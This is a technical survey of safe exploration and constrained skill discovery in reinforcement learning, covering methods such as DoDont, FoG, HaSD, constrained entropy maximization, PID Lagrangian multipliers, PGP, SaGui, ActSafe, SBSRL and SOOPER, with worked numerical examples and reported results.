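Every policy must achieve a task return of at least αJ*, where J* is the best achievable task return and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. If J* is 1,000 and α is 0.9, the minimum is 900. One policy trains on task reward alone, and its return serves as the estimate of J*. Each of the others trains on the diversity reward plus λ times the task reward, with a separate multiplier λ for each policy.

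Diversity depends on each policy's average features ψ, such as the average positions and speeds of the robot's joints. For policy i, the reward at a step with features f is f·(ψ_i − ψ_j), where j is the policy with the most similar averages. If policy i leans forward by 0.3 on average and policy j by 0.1, policy i gets more reward for leaning further forward.

Zahavy and colleagues' method can also limit the diversity itself. It multiplies the reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance between the two policies' averages and ℓ₀ is the distance the designer wants. The factor is 0.875 at half that distance and 0 at the full distance. Beyond that it is negative, which draws the policies back together.

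With a reward for standing, the method found policies that stood on both legs, stood on either leg, spread the legs or stamped. Zahavy and colleagues did not prove that their training procedure converges, and they did not compare the method with earlier ones.

Requiring a minimum return excludes behaviour that is bad at the current task but might be useful for a later one. An agent that has to stand well won't learn to crawl, even if a later task involves a low tunnel. Average features can also miss differences between policies. Running clockwise and running anticlockwise around the same circle both give the same average position and an average velocity of zero, so the two policies may look identical.

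### Teaching skills from good and bad examples

*Do's and Don'ts* describes DoDont, which uses short videos to learn what to avoid. The designer usually supplies four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A classifier p then learns to score each pair of consecutive frames near 1 if it resembles the wanted videos and near 0 if it resembles the unwanted ones.

DoDont uses this value as the distance limit in METRA's constraint:

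‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ p(s, s′)

An unwanted movement therefore counts as a short one, however far the robot actually moves. This version learned slowly, because the classifier affected the reward only after the encoder had adapted. The final method keeps METRA's limit of 1 and multiplies the reward by p instead:

r_I(s, s′, z) = p(s, s′)(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

If a running step and a rolling step both move the robot 1 unit in the encoded space, and p is 0.9 for running and 0.05 for rolling, the running step earns a reward of 0.9 and the rolling step earns 0.05, though rolling is still allowed.

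A four-legged robot trained with METRA mostly rolled along the ground. With DoDont it ran upright and covered more ground. It learned to run in all directions, even though the videos showed only a few. A single pair of videos was enough to teach it to run, but rewarding wanted behaviour without penalising unwanted behaviour worked poorly. On the two-legged cheetah, DoDont kept the robot out of an area marked as hazardous. In that test, multiplying the reward by the classifier's output worked better than adding the output to the reward, at every weight the researchers tried.

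Multiplying METRA's reward by the classifier's weight p has a possible weakness that the paper does not test. The weight reduces the penalty for moving the wrong way as well as the reward for moving the right way, so the rewards no longer telescope. Suppose a robot runs 1 unit in the direction of its code and then rolls back to where it started. Without the weight, it earns 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. If p is 1 for running and 0 for rolling, it earns 1 and then 0, so it can repeat the loop for more reward.

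The videos must also come from the same kind of environment, and the classifier may learn to rely on the wrong features in them. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) gave DoDont only camera images of a simulated cheetah on a coloured floor. The classifier relied on the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture, and the robot flipped over in more than 35% of episodes, compared with over 70% for plain METRA. The original DoDont experiments had avoided this problem by using a plain floor and giving the agent direct information about its state.

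### Replacing the videos with a written instruction

Yang and colleagues' own method, FoG, uses general-purpose AI models to judge the agent's behaviour. For camera images, it uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches text. If an image matches "stands normally" better than "flips over", the skill reward keeps its full value. Otherwise, FoG multiplies the reward by a number w below 1, usually 0. When the agent receives measurements instead of images, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring rule. In HalfCheetah, for example, the rule counted a body angle of more than 90 degrees as a flip.

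FoG flipped the cheetah less often than any other method that explored widely, while covering about as much ground as METRA and DoDont. It also worked for a quality that is hard to define in code. Yang and colleagues asked for a "twisted" humanoid posture, and ten people who compared videos picked FoG's skills as more twisted than METRA's 90% of the time. In the tests with hazardous areas, though, where the rule was easy to write, a hand-coded score of 1 in safe places and 0 elsewhere outperformed FoG.

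A slightly looser setting was sometimes safer than the strictest one. With w = 0, a four-legged robot flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but stayed close to its starting point. With w = 0.1, it stopped flipping and explored much farther. A robot on its back may have to pass through more unwanted positions before it can stand up, and with w = 0 it receives no reward for doing so. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse result at w = 0 to too little exploration, but did not test this explanation separately.

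Combining instructions caused a similar problem. When Yang and colleagues told the cheetah not to flip and to avoid the area on the right, it stopped flipping but did not avoid the area. They found that several instructions together could restrict exploration so much that the robot learned to follow only one, or did not move at all. FoG also judges each state separately, so it may miss unwanted behaviour that becomes obvious only over several steps.

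### Learning preferences during training

Videos and written instructions can cover only the problems that a designer expects. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) collects feedback while the agent is learning, so that a person can react to behaviour nobody predicted. The person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. If it gives the two stretches total rewards of 2 and 1, its predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e²/(e² + e), about 0.73.

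Their method, HaSD, adds this learned reward to an LSD-style reward with a fixed weight. This is closer to a fixed penalty than to a threshold constraint, because a skill can make up for some disliked behaviour by travelling farther. Training begins with the skill reward alone, because early behaviour is too limited for comparisons to be informative. HaSD does not protect against dangerous exploration in this phase.

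Hussonnois and colleagues tested the skills in a simulated room with four hazardous areas. After skill training, a controller learned to reach goals by choosing among the skills, without any information about the hazards:

| Method | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the safety cost by almost half while losing very little ability. The method that put preferences first was even safer, but its skills covered too little of the room to reach many goals.

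Most of the human feedback was simulated with a formula. With only 40 simulated comparisons, HaSD was no better than LSD at following the preferences. In another test, the researchers made 1,400 real comparisons themselves in an hour and used them to train a reward model, which then supplied the feedback during skill training. The results were similar to those with the formula, though noisier. This is encouraging for a simple room, but a robot with more complicated behaviour would probably need many more comparisons. *COLLIE* (2026) aims to reduce this effort by guiding skill discovery with a small number of human labels and no additional training for the guidance.

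A higher weight on preferences makes skills safer but less varied. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that takes the weight as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training without giving more feedback. This is useful because people may disagree about how much variety to give up. But the agent also has to practise the less cautious settings, which may be unacceptable on a physical robot.

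### A threshold for every skill

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* uses a stricter rule for learning on real robots. The designer lists the safe states and defines a cost c(s) that is zero or negative in those states and positive everywhere else. The robot looks for varied skills subject to

C(s, z) ≤ 0 for every skill z

where C(s, z) is the expected discounted sum of future costs when the robot follows skill z from state s. Unlike HaSD's weighted sum, this rule does not let a skill make up for danger by being more novel.

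The costs assigned to safe states determine how strict the limit is. Suppose each safe step has a cost of −0.1 and a fall has a cost of 1. If we ignore the discount, 20 safe steps and one fall add up to −1, so the skill meets the limit despite the fall. If safe steps have a cost of 0, any chance of a fall violates the limit. Even then, the robot has to estimate C from experience or a learned model, and its estimate may be wrong for a skill it has barely tried. The hand-written list may also exclude useful behaviour. If every position on the ground is listed as unsafe, the robot can't deliberately practise getting up after a fall.

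## How can exploration be held within a safety budget?

An agent that explores without a task can still have a safety budget, which limits the average cost it may run up in an episode. The designer asks for the most even coverage that the budget allows:

maximise H(d_π) subject to C(π) ≤ ξ

H(d_π) is the state entropy, C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and ξ is the budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process with state entropy in place of the reward. A multiplier or a penalty can keep the average cost close to the budget, but neither rules out individual accidents, and both need a cost function that covers the real hazards.

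### An example with three states

Suppose an agent can divide its time in any way among two safe states and one hazardous state, and at most 10% of its visits may be hazardous. Without the limit, the best policy spends a third of its time in each state and has an entropy of log 3, about 1.099. With the limit, the best policy uses the full 10% and divides the rest equally. Its entropy is

−(0.45 log 0.45 + 0.45 log 0.45 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.949

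The multiplier λ is the penalty on hazardous visits at which the agent would choose this split even without the safety budget. If h is the hazardous share of visits, entropy rises with h at a rate of log((1 − h)/(2h)). At h = 0.1 the rate is log 4.5, so λ is about 1.50. For any penalty λ, the best hazardous share is 1/(1 + 2e^λ), which is a third at λ = 0, about 16% at λ = 1 and about 6% at λ = 2.

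A 10% limit still allows 100 hazardous visits in 1,000 steps. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that such a limit, like any expected-cost budget, restricts only the average.

Lowering the limit helps, but the penalty needed to enforce it rises quickly, from about 3.9 for a limit of 1% to 6.2 for a limit of 0.1%. No finite penalty brings the share to exactly zero, because the first few visits to a neglected state add so much entropy. Maximising entropy under a budget therefore suits hazards that the agent can survive. If a single visit would destroy the robot, the designer needs a guarantee of safety at every step.

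### Convex over visits, hard over policies

If the designer could choose the visit frequencies directly, this would be a convex problem, in which a search that keeps improving can't get stuck at a second-best answer. Suppose an agent flips a coin before each episode to decide which of two policies to follow. Its visit frequencies are the average of the two policies' frequencies, and its expected cost is the average of their expected costs. If both policies are within the budget, the mixture is too. The entropy of the mixture's visit frequencies is at least the average of the two policies' entropies.

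Averaging the policies' action probabilities doesn't have this property. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example, and another map of the same size illustrates it. From the start, the agent goes left or right. The left room leads to A or B, and the right room leads to B or C. One policy goes left two-thirds of the time and then picks A or B equally often, but always picks C from the right room. The other policy is its mirror image. Both reach A, B and C equally often, which maximizes the entropy of the final state. If the agent averages their action probabilities in every state, it reaches A and C 37.5% of the time each and B only 25%, and the entropy falls from 1.099 to 1.082.

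A neural network makes the link between the adjustable weights and the visit frequencies even more complicated, so training may settle on a poor policy. State entropy also isn't a sum of fixed rewards, because the amount a visit adds depends on how often the policy already visits that state. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms therefore can't maximise it directly.

### Constrained Entropy Maximization

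Yang and Spaan (2023) proposed a practical algorithm for this problem, Constrained Entropy Maximization (*CEM*). In each round, CEM runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses their average cost for the usual multiplier update. It then adjusts the policy to increase the entropy minus λ times the cost, estimating the entropy from the distances between visited states and their nearest neighbours, much as Liu and Abbeel do. This estimate uses data from the old policy and becomes unreliable as the policy changes. CEM therefore stops adjusting when the KL divergence between the new and old visit distributions reaches a set limit, then discards the batch and collects another.

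The budget applies to undiscounted costs. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle, where energy used late in a trip drains the battery as much as energy used early. But undiscounted sums over long episodes are noisy, and training on them tends to be unstable. CEM therefore uses discounted costs to update the policy and undiscounted costs to update λ. This works if the two kinds of cost rise and fall together, which is approximately true when episodes are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

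Yang and Spaan also show that λ ends up near its best value if every policy update comes close to the best policy for the current λ. The proof assumes that costs depend on states rather than actions, and that the problem is strongly convex in the visit frequencies, which may require adding a regularisation term. The condition on policy updates is the hardest to meet because a neural network may not find a nearly optimal policy, so we can infer little from the guarantee about CEM's results in complex environments.

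The experiments covered five environments, from a two-dimensional map with a hazard in the middle to a simulated car that had to avoid moving obstacles, with ten runs of each method. MEPOL, which maximises state entropy without a budget, explored well everywhere but broke the safety limit. Two baselines that encouraged random actions under the limit became safe but explored poorly in three of the five environments, even though one had a novelty bonus. Only CEM explored widely and met the limit by the end of training.

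Random actions also worked badly in a study with several agents. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) trained teams of simulated rovers to gather at points of interest without colliding. Their method rewards rovers for new observations and uses multipliers to limit collisions. Teams trained this way had about half as many collisions as unconstrained teams and earned a similar task reward.

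Under a tight collision limit, constrained rovers given a bonus for random actions did worst at the task. They kept breaking the limit, so their multipliers grew without bound. Rovers with no exploration bonus collided slightly less than those rewarded for new observations, but earned much less task reward. In other tests, Aydeniz and colleagues saw constrained agents stand still early in training to avoid collisions and then fail the task. A novelty bonus can therefore make a safety constraint more useful by giving agents a reason to look for safe ways to act.

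### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier responds to a violation gradually, and may keep rising after the policy has begun to correct itself. In the three-state example, suppose λ starts at 0 with a step size of 2, and a third of the agent's visits are initially hazardous. After each update of λ, the policy moves a quarter of the way towards the best hazardous share for the new λ. The share drops below the 10% limit after nine rounds, but by then λ is 2.04, above the 1.50 that would hold the share at the limit. The share therefore keeps falling, to about 7.4%, before rising slightly above the limit again. These swings soon die out, but noise in real training can keep starting new ones.

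Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. With e for the cost minus the budget, the multiplier becomes

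λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (latest increase in cost))

where the K's are constants that the designer chooses. The proportional term disappears as soon as the violation does, and the derivative term can raise the price before the agent reaches the limit. Their method set a new record on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

Later tests support this approach. In the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), multiplier methods swung more than methods that correct each policy update to satisfy the limit, and they swung most in highly random navigation tasks. The agent was in the most unsafe range less often when the multiplier had the extra terms than when it was an ordinary one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports even smaller swings with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, though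 only in simulation. A separate multiplier for each state can make the swings worse. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reason is that the network producing the multipliers may wrongly penalise safe areas near a hazard.

### A penalty on the excess

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, do without a multiplier. Their method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), maximises

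H(d_π) − β max(0, C(π) − ξ)²

where β is a constant and H measures coverage of state-action pairs instead of states alone. An ordinary fixed penalty applies to every unit of cost, while this one applies only to the excess over the budget. The effective price is 2β times the current excess. It falls to zero as soon as the excess disappears, so past violations can't cause an overshoot.

The drawback is that the best policy under the penalty slightly exceeds the budget, because the penalty only starts to discourage hazards once the policy passes the limit. In the three-state example, the hazardous share falls from 15.1% at β = 10 to 10.7% at β = 100 and 10.07% at β = 1,000. A designer can allow for this by setting a slightly lower limit.

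PGP turns its objective into a temporary reward for each state and action, so that it can use an ordinary training step. It runs a batch of episodes, estimates the visit frequencies d(s, a), and sets the reward to

−log d(s, a) − 2β × excess × c(s, a)

leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the policy. It then takes one training step on this reward and starts again with a new batch. If the agent in the three-state example visits every state equally often and β is 10, the reward is 1.10 for the safe states and −3.57 for the hazard. If the hazardous share falls to 5%, there is no penalty. The reward is then 3.00 for the hazard and only 0.74 for each safe state, which draws the agent back towards the hazard. This is a good illustration of how entropy treats a safety budget as an allowance to spend.

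Wolf and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ε, PGP's final policy has expected entropy within ε of the best achievable and an expected constraint violation of at most ε. An earlier method by Ying and colleagues (2025) has guarantees only for averages over all the policies produced during training. In such an average, a policy that stays under the limit can offset one that exceeds it, and averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't generally produce a usable policy.

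PGP's proof requires a number of episodes that grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 64. It also assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions
- a smooth entropy measure, which the designer can get by adding a small constant inside the logarithm
- a well-behaved relation between the policy's parameters and its visit frequencies, which Wolf and colleagues verify for policies stored as tables
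- strong duality, meaning that some finite price on violations gives the same best value as the constraint itself

With the exact entropy, a limit of zero in the three-state example violates the last assumption, because no finite penalty is large enough to enforce it. The guarantee doesn't cover the continuous robot tasks that Wolf and colleagues also tested.

Their first test was a small grid world with four holes. Each visit to a hole cost 50, every other visit cost −0.001, and the average had to be zero or less. This allows about one hole visit in 50,000. The second test was SafeCartpole, in which a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a stretch of track. Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with a tuned version of the method of Ying and colleagues, which uses a multiplier, and counted how often the policies late in training met the limit to within a small tolerance:

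| Test | Allowed excess | PGP | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
| Grid world | 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |
| SafeCartpole | 0.1 | 96.89% | 70.03% |
| SafeCartpole | 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |

In the grid world, an excess of 0.1 corresponds to about one hole visit in 500, a hundred times the intended rate, and an excess of 0.01 to about one in 4,500. PGP also explored better in SafeCartpole, where 86% of its late policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% for the multiplier method.

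The results are strong evidence that PGP is steadier than a basic multiplier, but they don't compare it with CEM or with Stooke and colleagues' multiplier, which is designed to reduce the same oscillation. The percentages cover only the last part of training (1,000 rounds in the grid world and 500 in SafeCartpole), so they exclude any earlier accidents.

PGP was easy to tune. In the grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 barely changed the final entropy, though training took about 10,000 rounds to converge instead of 2,200. Batches of eight episodes were enough, far fewer than one would expect from the theory. The right β depends on the scale of the costs. When Wolf and colleagues reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β.

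The method can also use other limits. In one test, Wolf and colleagues capped the KL divergence between a moving point's distribution of visits and that of a reference policy that always headed for the centre. As they loosened the cap, the point covered the space more evenly.

### Training a safe explorer first

An agent can do the dangerous part of its learning in a simulator and use what it learns to stay safe in the real world. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) call their version SaGui, short for "safe guide", in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*. The guide is a policy trained without a task reward, in a controlled setting where accidents are acceptable. It earns one bonus for the distance it moves at each step and another for varied actions, subject to a limit on expected cost. When the real task is known, a second policy, the student, learns to perform it.

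The student's reward includes the term

λ log π_guide(a | s)

which is larger for actions that the guide would probably take. The weight λ is the student's own safety multiplier, so the student imitates the guide closely while it is breaking the limit and more loosely once it is safe. Suppose the guide would take one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. At λ = 1, the first action has an advantage of log 50, about 3.9. At λ = 0.1, the advantage is only 0.39, and the task reward can easily outweigh it.

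The guide can also take control. The student acts from the start of each episode, but after the first unsafe event the guide acts until the episode ends. This limits further damage but does not prevent the first unsafe event.

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three navigation tasks in Safety Gym. SaGui stayed within the safety limit throughout training on the target task, as did a rival method whose expert had already learned that task. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early on. Starting the student as a copy of a pre-trained safe policy didn't prevent these early violations and sometimes made them worse. The student also broke the limit early in training when it acted without the guide. Training was safe when only the guide acted, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

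The guide's safety carries over to the real task only if the actions are the same, the real safety limit is at least as loose as the simulator's, and the simulator reproduces everything that affects safety costs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may be useless if the costs change. Their evaluation also leaves out the guide's training, including its accidents, which is reasonable if the guide trains in a simulator but not if it trains on a physical robot.

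Yang and Spaan later used SaGui to test whether better exploration makes a better guide, comparing three guides on two tasks. A guide trained by MEPOL, without a safety limit, helped the student earn high rewards quickly but made training no safer than learning from scratch. A very cautious guide kept the student safe, but the student earned less than one without a guide. With a guide trained by CEM, the student earned high rewards quickly and stayed within the limit. This is the best evidence that exploring within a budget has practical value, though the comparison with MEPOL's guide is slightly uneven because Yang and Spaan didn't let that guide take over after an accident.

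### Hazards that the cost leaves out

All of these methods limit a measured or predicted cost, which may differ from the actual danger. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes between hazards missing from the cost function and hazards the agent's model underestimates. A missing hazard is harder to notice. If the designer of the three-state example forgets to assign a cost to the hazardous state, the agent visits that state about 333 times in 1,000 steps, but the recorded cost stays at zero and λ never rises. Maximizing entropy makes the omission worse because the agent seeks out states that a task-focused agent might never enter.

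Underestimating a cost can be just as dangerous, but it leaves a visible sign. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has zero reward and cost, while the unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1. The agent trains on a learned model that has never recorded the unsafe event and therefore predicts zero cost for both actions. Real accidents still raise the multiplier λ after every update. With a step size of 0.5, λ reaches 50 after 100 updates, but the penalty on the unsafe action is 50 × 0, so the agent keeps choosing it however high λ goes. A multiplier that keeps growing while behaviour stays the same is therefore a useful warning that the cost model is wrong.

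The average cost of rare, severe accidents is especially easy to underestimate. Suppose one episode in 100 has a cost of 100 and the rest have none. The average cost is 1, but a batch of 50 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a similar error in costs learned from human preferences. A standard model assumes that costs are spread symmetrically, so it underestimates the average and wrongly indicates that the agent is within its limit.

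One remedy is an intrinsic cost that makes the agent more cautious near states where it has had accidents. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found that this worked better than adding a constant to every cost estimate. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Because the intrinsic cost is based on remembered accidents, it doesn't protect against hazards that the agent has never met or to which the designer has assigned no cost.

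Another approach limits each exploratory change to what the remaining budget allows. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies this to agents that collect data with a more exploratory policy than the one they are training. If the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the full change would add 5, the method makes only two-fifths of the change. This works only if the predictions are accurate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be early in training.

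## Can a curious agent stay safe while it is still learning?

A safety budget is hardest to keep at the start of training, when the agent doesn't yet know what causes harm. An agent can stay within its budget from the first episode if it starts with some reliable knowledge, such as a policy that is already safe or a rule that identifies dangerous actions. Recent methods use curiosity to build on this knowledge, but none learns safely without it. Some have trained without violations in simulation and on a real remote-controlled car. Safe exploration also has a theoretical limit, because an agent that is guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every possible environment will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated if its world stays dangerous.

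### Learning about danger from a safe distance

Suppose a robot has to take a corner as fast as it can, and skidding is unsafe. The direct way to find out how much it skids at a given speed is to drive at that speed. If the robot never tries a new speed, it stays safe but doesn't improve.

The robot can make progress if it can learn about slightly higher speeds by driving at a lower one. It also needs a safe starting speed and a limit on how abruptly the cost can change. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm for agents that know their reward and cost functions but not how their actions change the state.

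The agent first learns a model of these changes. In the theoretical version, the model is a Gaussian process, which gives every prediction a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. The true value should lie within βσ of the mean, where a larger β gives a wider, more cautious range. If the predicted distance from a wall is 2 metres, σ is 0.1 metres and β is 3, the true distance should be between 1.7 and 2.3 metres. Any dynamics function f that stays within these ranges everywhere counts as plausible.

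Next, the agent judges each policy by its cost under the worst plausible dynamics:

P(π) = max over plausible f of J_c(π, f)

A new policy π joins the safe set if the set already contains a policy π′ for which

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the cost limit, and D is an upper bound on how much more π could cost than π′. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost of the robot's starting speed is somewhere between 1 and 7. If each extra metre per second can add at most 2 to the cost, the robot may go up to 1.5 metres per second faster than its starting speed. When more driving narrows the range to 3–5, it may go up to 2.5 metres per second faster than its starting speed. It can then gather data at the new speeds and extend the safe set again.

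Curiosity determines which safe policy the agent tries. The intrinsic reward for each step is the size of the model's uncertainty, ‖σ(s, a)‖, and the agent picks the policy in the safe set that could collect the most intrinsic reward under any plausible dynamics. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent drops the intrinsic reward and maximises task reward within the safe set. The intrinsic reward matters for performance because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that maximised only task reward might never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

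As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Like the budgets in the last section, this limits only the average cost. The proof requires smooth dynamics, a smooth cost function and at least one safe starting policy. They also prove that the agent eventually does almost as well as the best policy it could reach by safe expansion. In the proof, the number of episodes this takes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

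### ActSafe in practice

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied on the model's mean predictions broke them, as did OPAX, a curiosity method with no safety constraint. On the pendulum task, ActSafe's more cautious exploration led to a lower final reward than either of the other methods achieved.

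The exact safe set is too hard to compute, so the practical version keeps only policies whose own worst-case cost is within the limit. For tasks with camera images, it replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Untrained networks cannot predict danger, so As and colleagues let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was 4% of the training run, or 200 full episodes.

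After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than three other methods on the Safety Gym navigation tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. On three versions with rare rewards, it did far better than an agent without a curiosity bonus and broke the limit only once. These results don't show that an agent can learn safely from scratch. A physical robot would need to warm up in a supervised place or a simulator. In one test of the simulator option, ActSafe trained in a simulated environment and then moved to one with different motor and floor settings. It did not always stay safe there when As and colleagues removed its pessimism or its constrained optimiser.

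Safety constraints can also speed up exploration. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, 1 million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX also spent time in unsafe states, while ActSafe had a smaller area to explore. This advantage depends on the agent being able to reach the reward safely.

### Exploring only when the task teaches too little

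ActSafe's designer has to decide how many episodes to spend on exploration, and the agent ignores its task during all of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the curiosity bonus with a threshold constraint. Their method, SBSRL, chooses the policy that solves

maximise J_E(π) subject to U(π) ≥ u and J_c(π, f_m) ≤ ξ − Δ for every sampled model f_m

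U(π) is the total uncertainty the agent expects to encounter while following policy π, and u is the minimum required. If u is 3 and the best policy for the task has an expected uncertainty of 4, the agent follows that policy. Once more data has reduced the policy's uncertainty to 2, the agent has to choose a slightly less rewarding policy that still reaches 3. Exploration ends when no safe policy reaches 3.

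This removes the bonus weight τ, but the designer still has to choose u. Vignola and colleagues found that exploration ends too early if u is too high, and that a very low u slows learning. In theory, a poor choice affects only performance, because the safety constraint is separate.

SBSRL also avoids searching for the worst plausible model by drawing models at random and requiring the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit, tightened by a margin Δ, in all of them. This works if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being close, 29 samples make it 95% likely that at least one is. If the chance is one in a thousand, the agent needs almost 3,000. The chance that the proof can guarantee for each sample shrinks exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so the number of samples needed in theory can be very large. Vignola and colleagues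 used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process tests.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the guarantee holds in every episode. The designer must supply a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe by some margin under every model within that bound.

On the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, SBSRL achieved nearly optimal returns with no violations in five runs each. The main experiments used a simpler sampling procedure than the proof does, but the proof's procedure gave similar returns, also with no violations. A third procedure, which drew new models after each episode, slightly exceeded the cart-and-pole limit of 1.5, and its worst excess averaged about 0.025. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe used three or five episodes of pure exploration. This result supports exploring only when necessary, though it comes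 from just one simple task.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a tyre and reach a goal. They started with recordings of real drives and used neural networks, to which the proof does not apply. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its collision limit. A version that relied on the networks' average prediction did worse on the collision measure.

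### Falling back on a cautious policy

In SaGui, the guide took control only after the first unsafe event. SOOPER, the method Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, switches to a cautious policy before the agent can exceed its budget. At every step, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes the action it wants and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

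Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the pessimistic estimate for its next action is 5, the total is 9 and the action is allowed. If the agent has used 5 and the estimate is 6, the total is 11 and the agent follows the cautious policy instead. The agent therefore explores only while enough of the budget remains to fall back on the cautious policy.

The agent can try dangerous behaviour in its learned model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. If that estimate is 20 and another safe route would earn 30, the agent learns to take the other route. SOOPER adds an intrinsic bonus for model uncertainty to the task reward from the start, so it has no separate exploration phase.

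Wendl and colleagues prove that each episode's expected cost stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove an upper bound on the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. Apart from a factor for the complexity of the dynamics, this bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound on total loss and halves the bound on average loss per episode. ActSafe's theorem gives no such bound for its exploration phase.

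The proof depends heavily on the cautious policy. This policy must be safe under every initially plausible model, and its cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A policy that is safe only on familiar routes may not meet the second condition after the agent has explored somewhere new.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five, and did at least as well as any other method that stayed safe. On a real race car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five runs while staying within the limit.

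### Safety at every step

ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER all limit the expected cost of an episode. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a simpler problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, but it must know in advance how its actions move it around a finite map, which starting cells are safe, and how quickly safety can change from place to place.

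For example, a rover might explore a map where a cell is safe if its safety score is at least 3. If one cell scores at least 5 and scores change by at most 1 per metre, every cell within 2 metres of it is safe. The rover enters such a cell only if it can get there and back through safe cells, so it won't go down a slope it can't climb back up. It explores by going to the cell with the most uncertain score on the edge of the known safe area. On grid worlds and real Martian terrain data, this method had no safety violations and found nearly three times as many safe cells as a Gaussian-process method.

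*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield based on an external rule instead of learning what is safe. It assumes a function g(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is forbidden. The shield replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, so if the agent chooses to steer at 0.9 and the rule allows at most 0.6, it steers at 0.6. The agent earns a bonus for varied actions rather than for novelty, but the same shield could be used with a curiosity bonus.

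*Guardian* proves that an idealised version of the learning process converges to the best values achievable with allowed actions. It doesn't prove that those actions are safe, which depends entirely on the rule that allows them. The practical version also has a small mismatch between how often the agent takes each action and what its value estimates assume. Suppose the agent gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.5 and two allowed actions 0.25 each. Replacing the forbidden action with the nearest allowed one results in probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but the value estimates assume 0.5 each.

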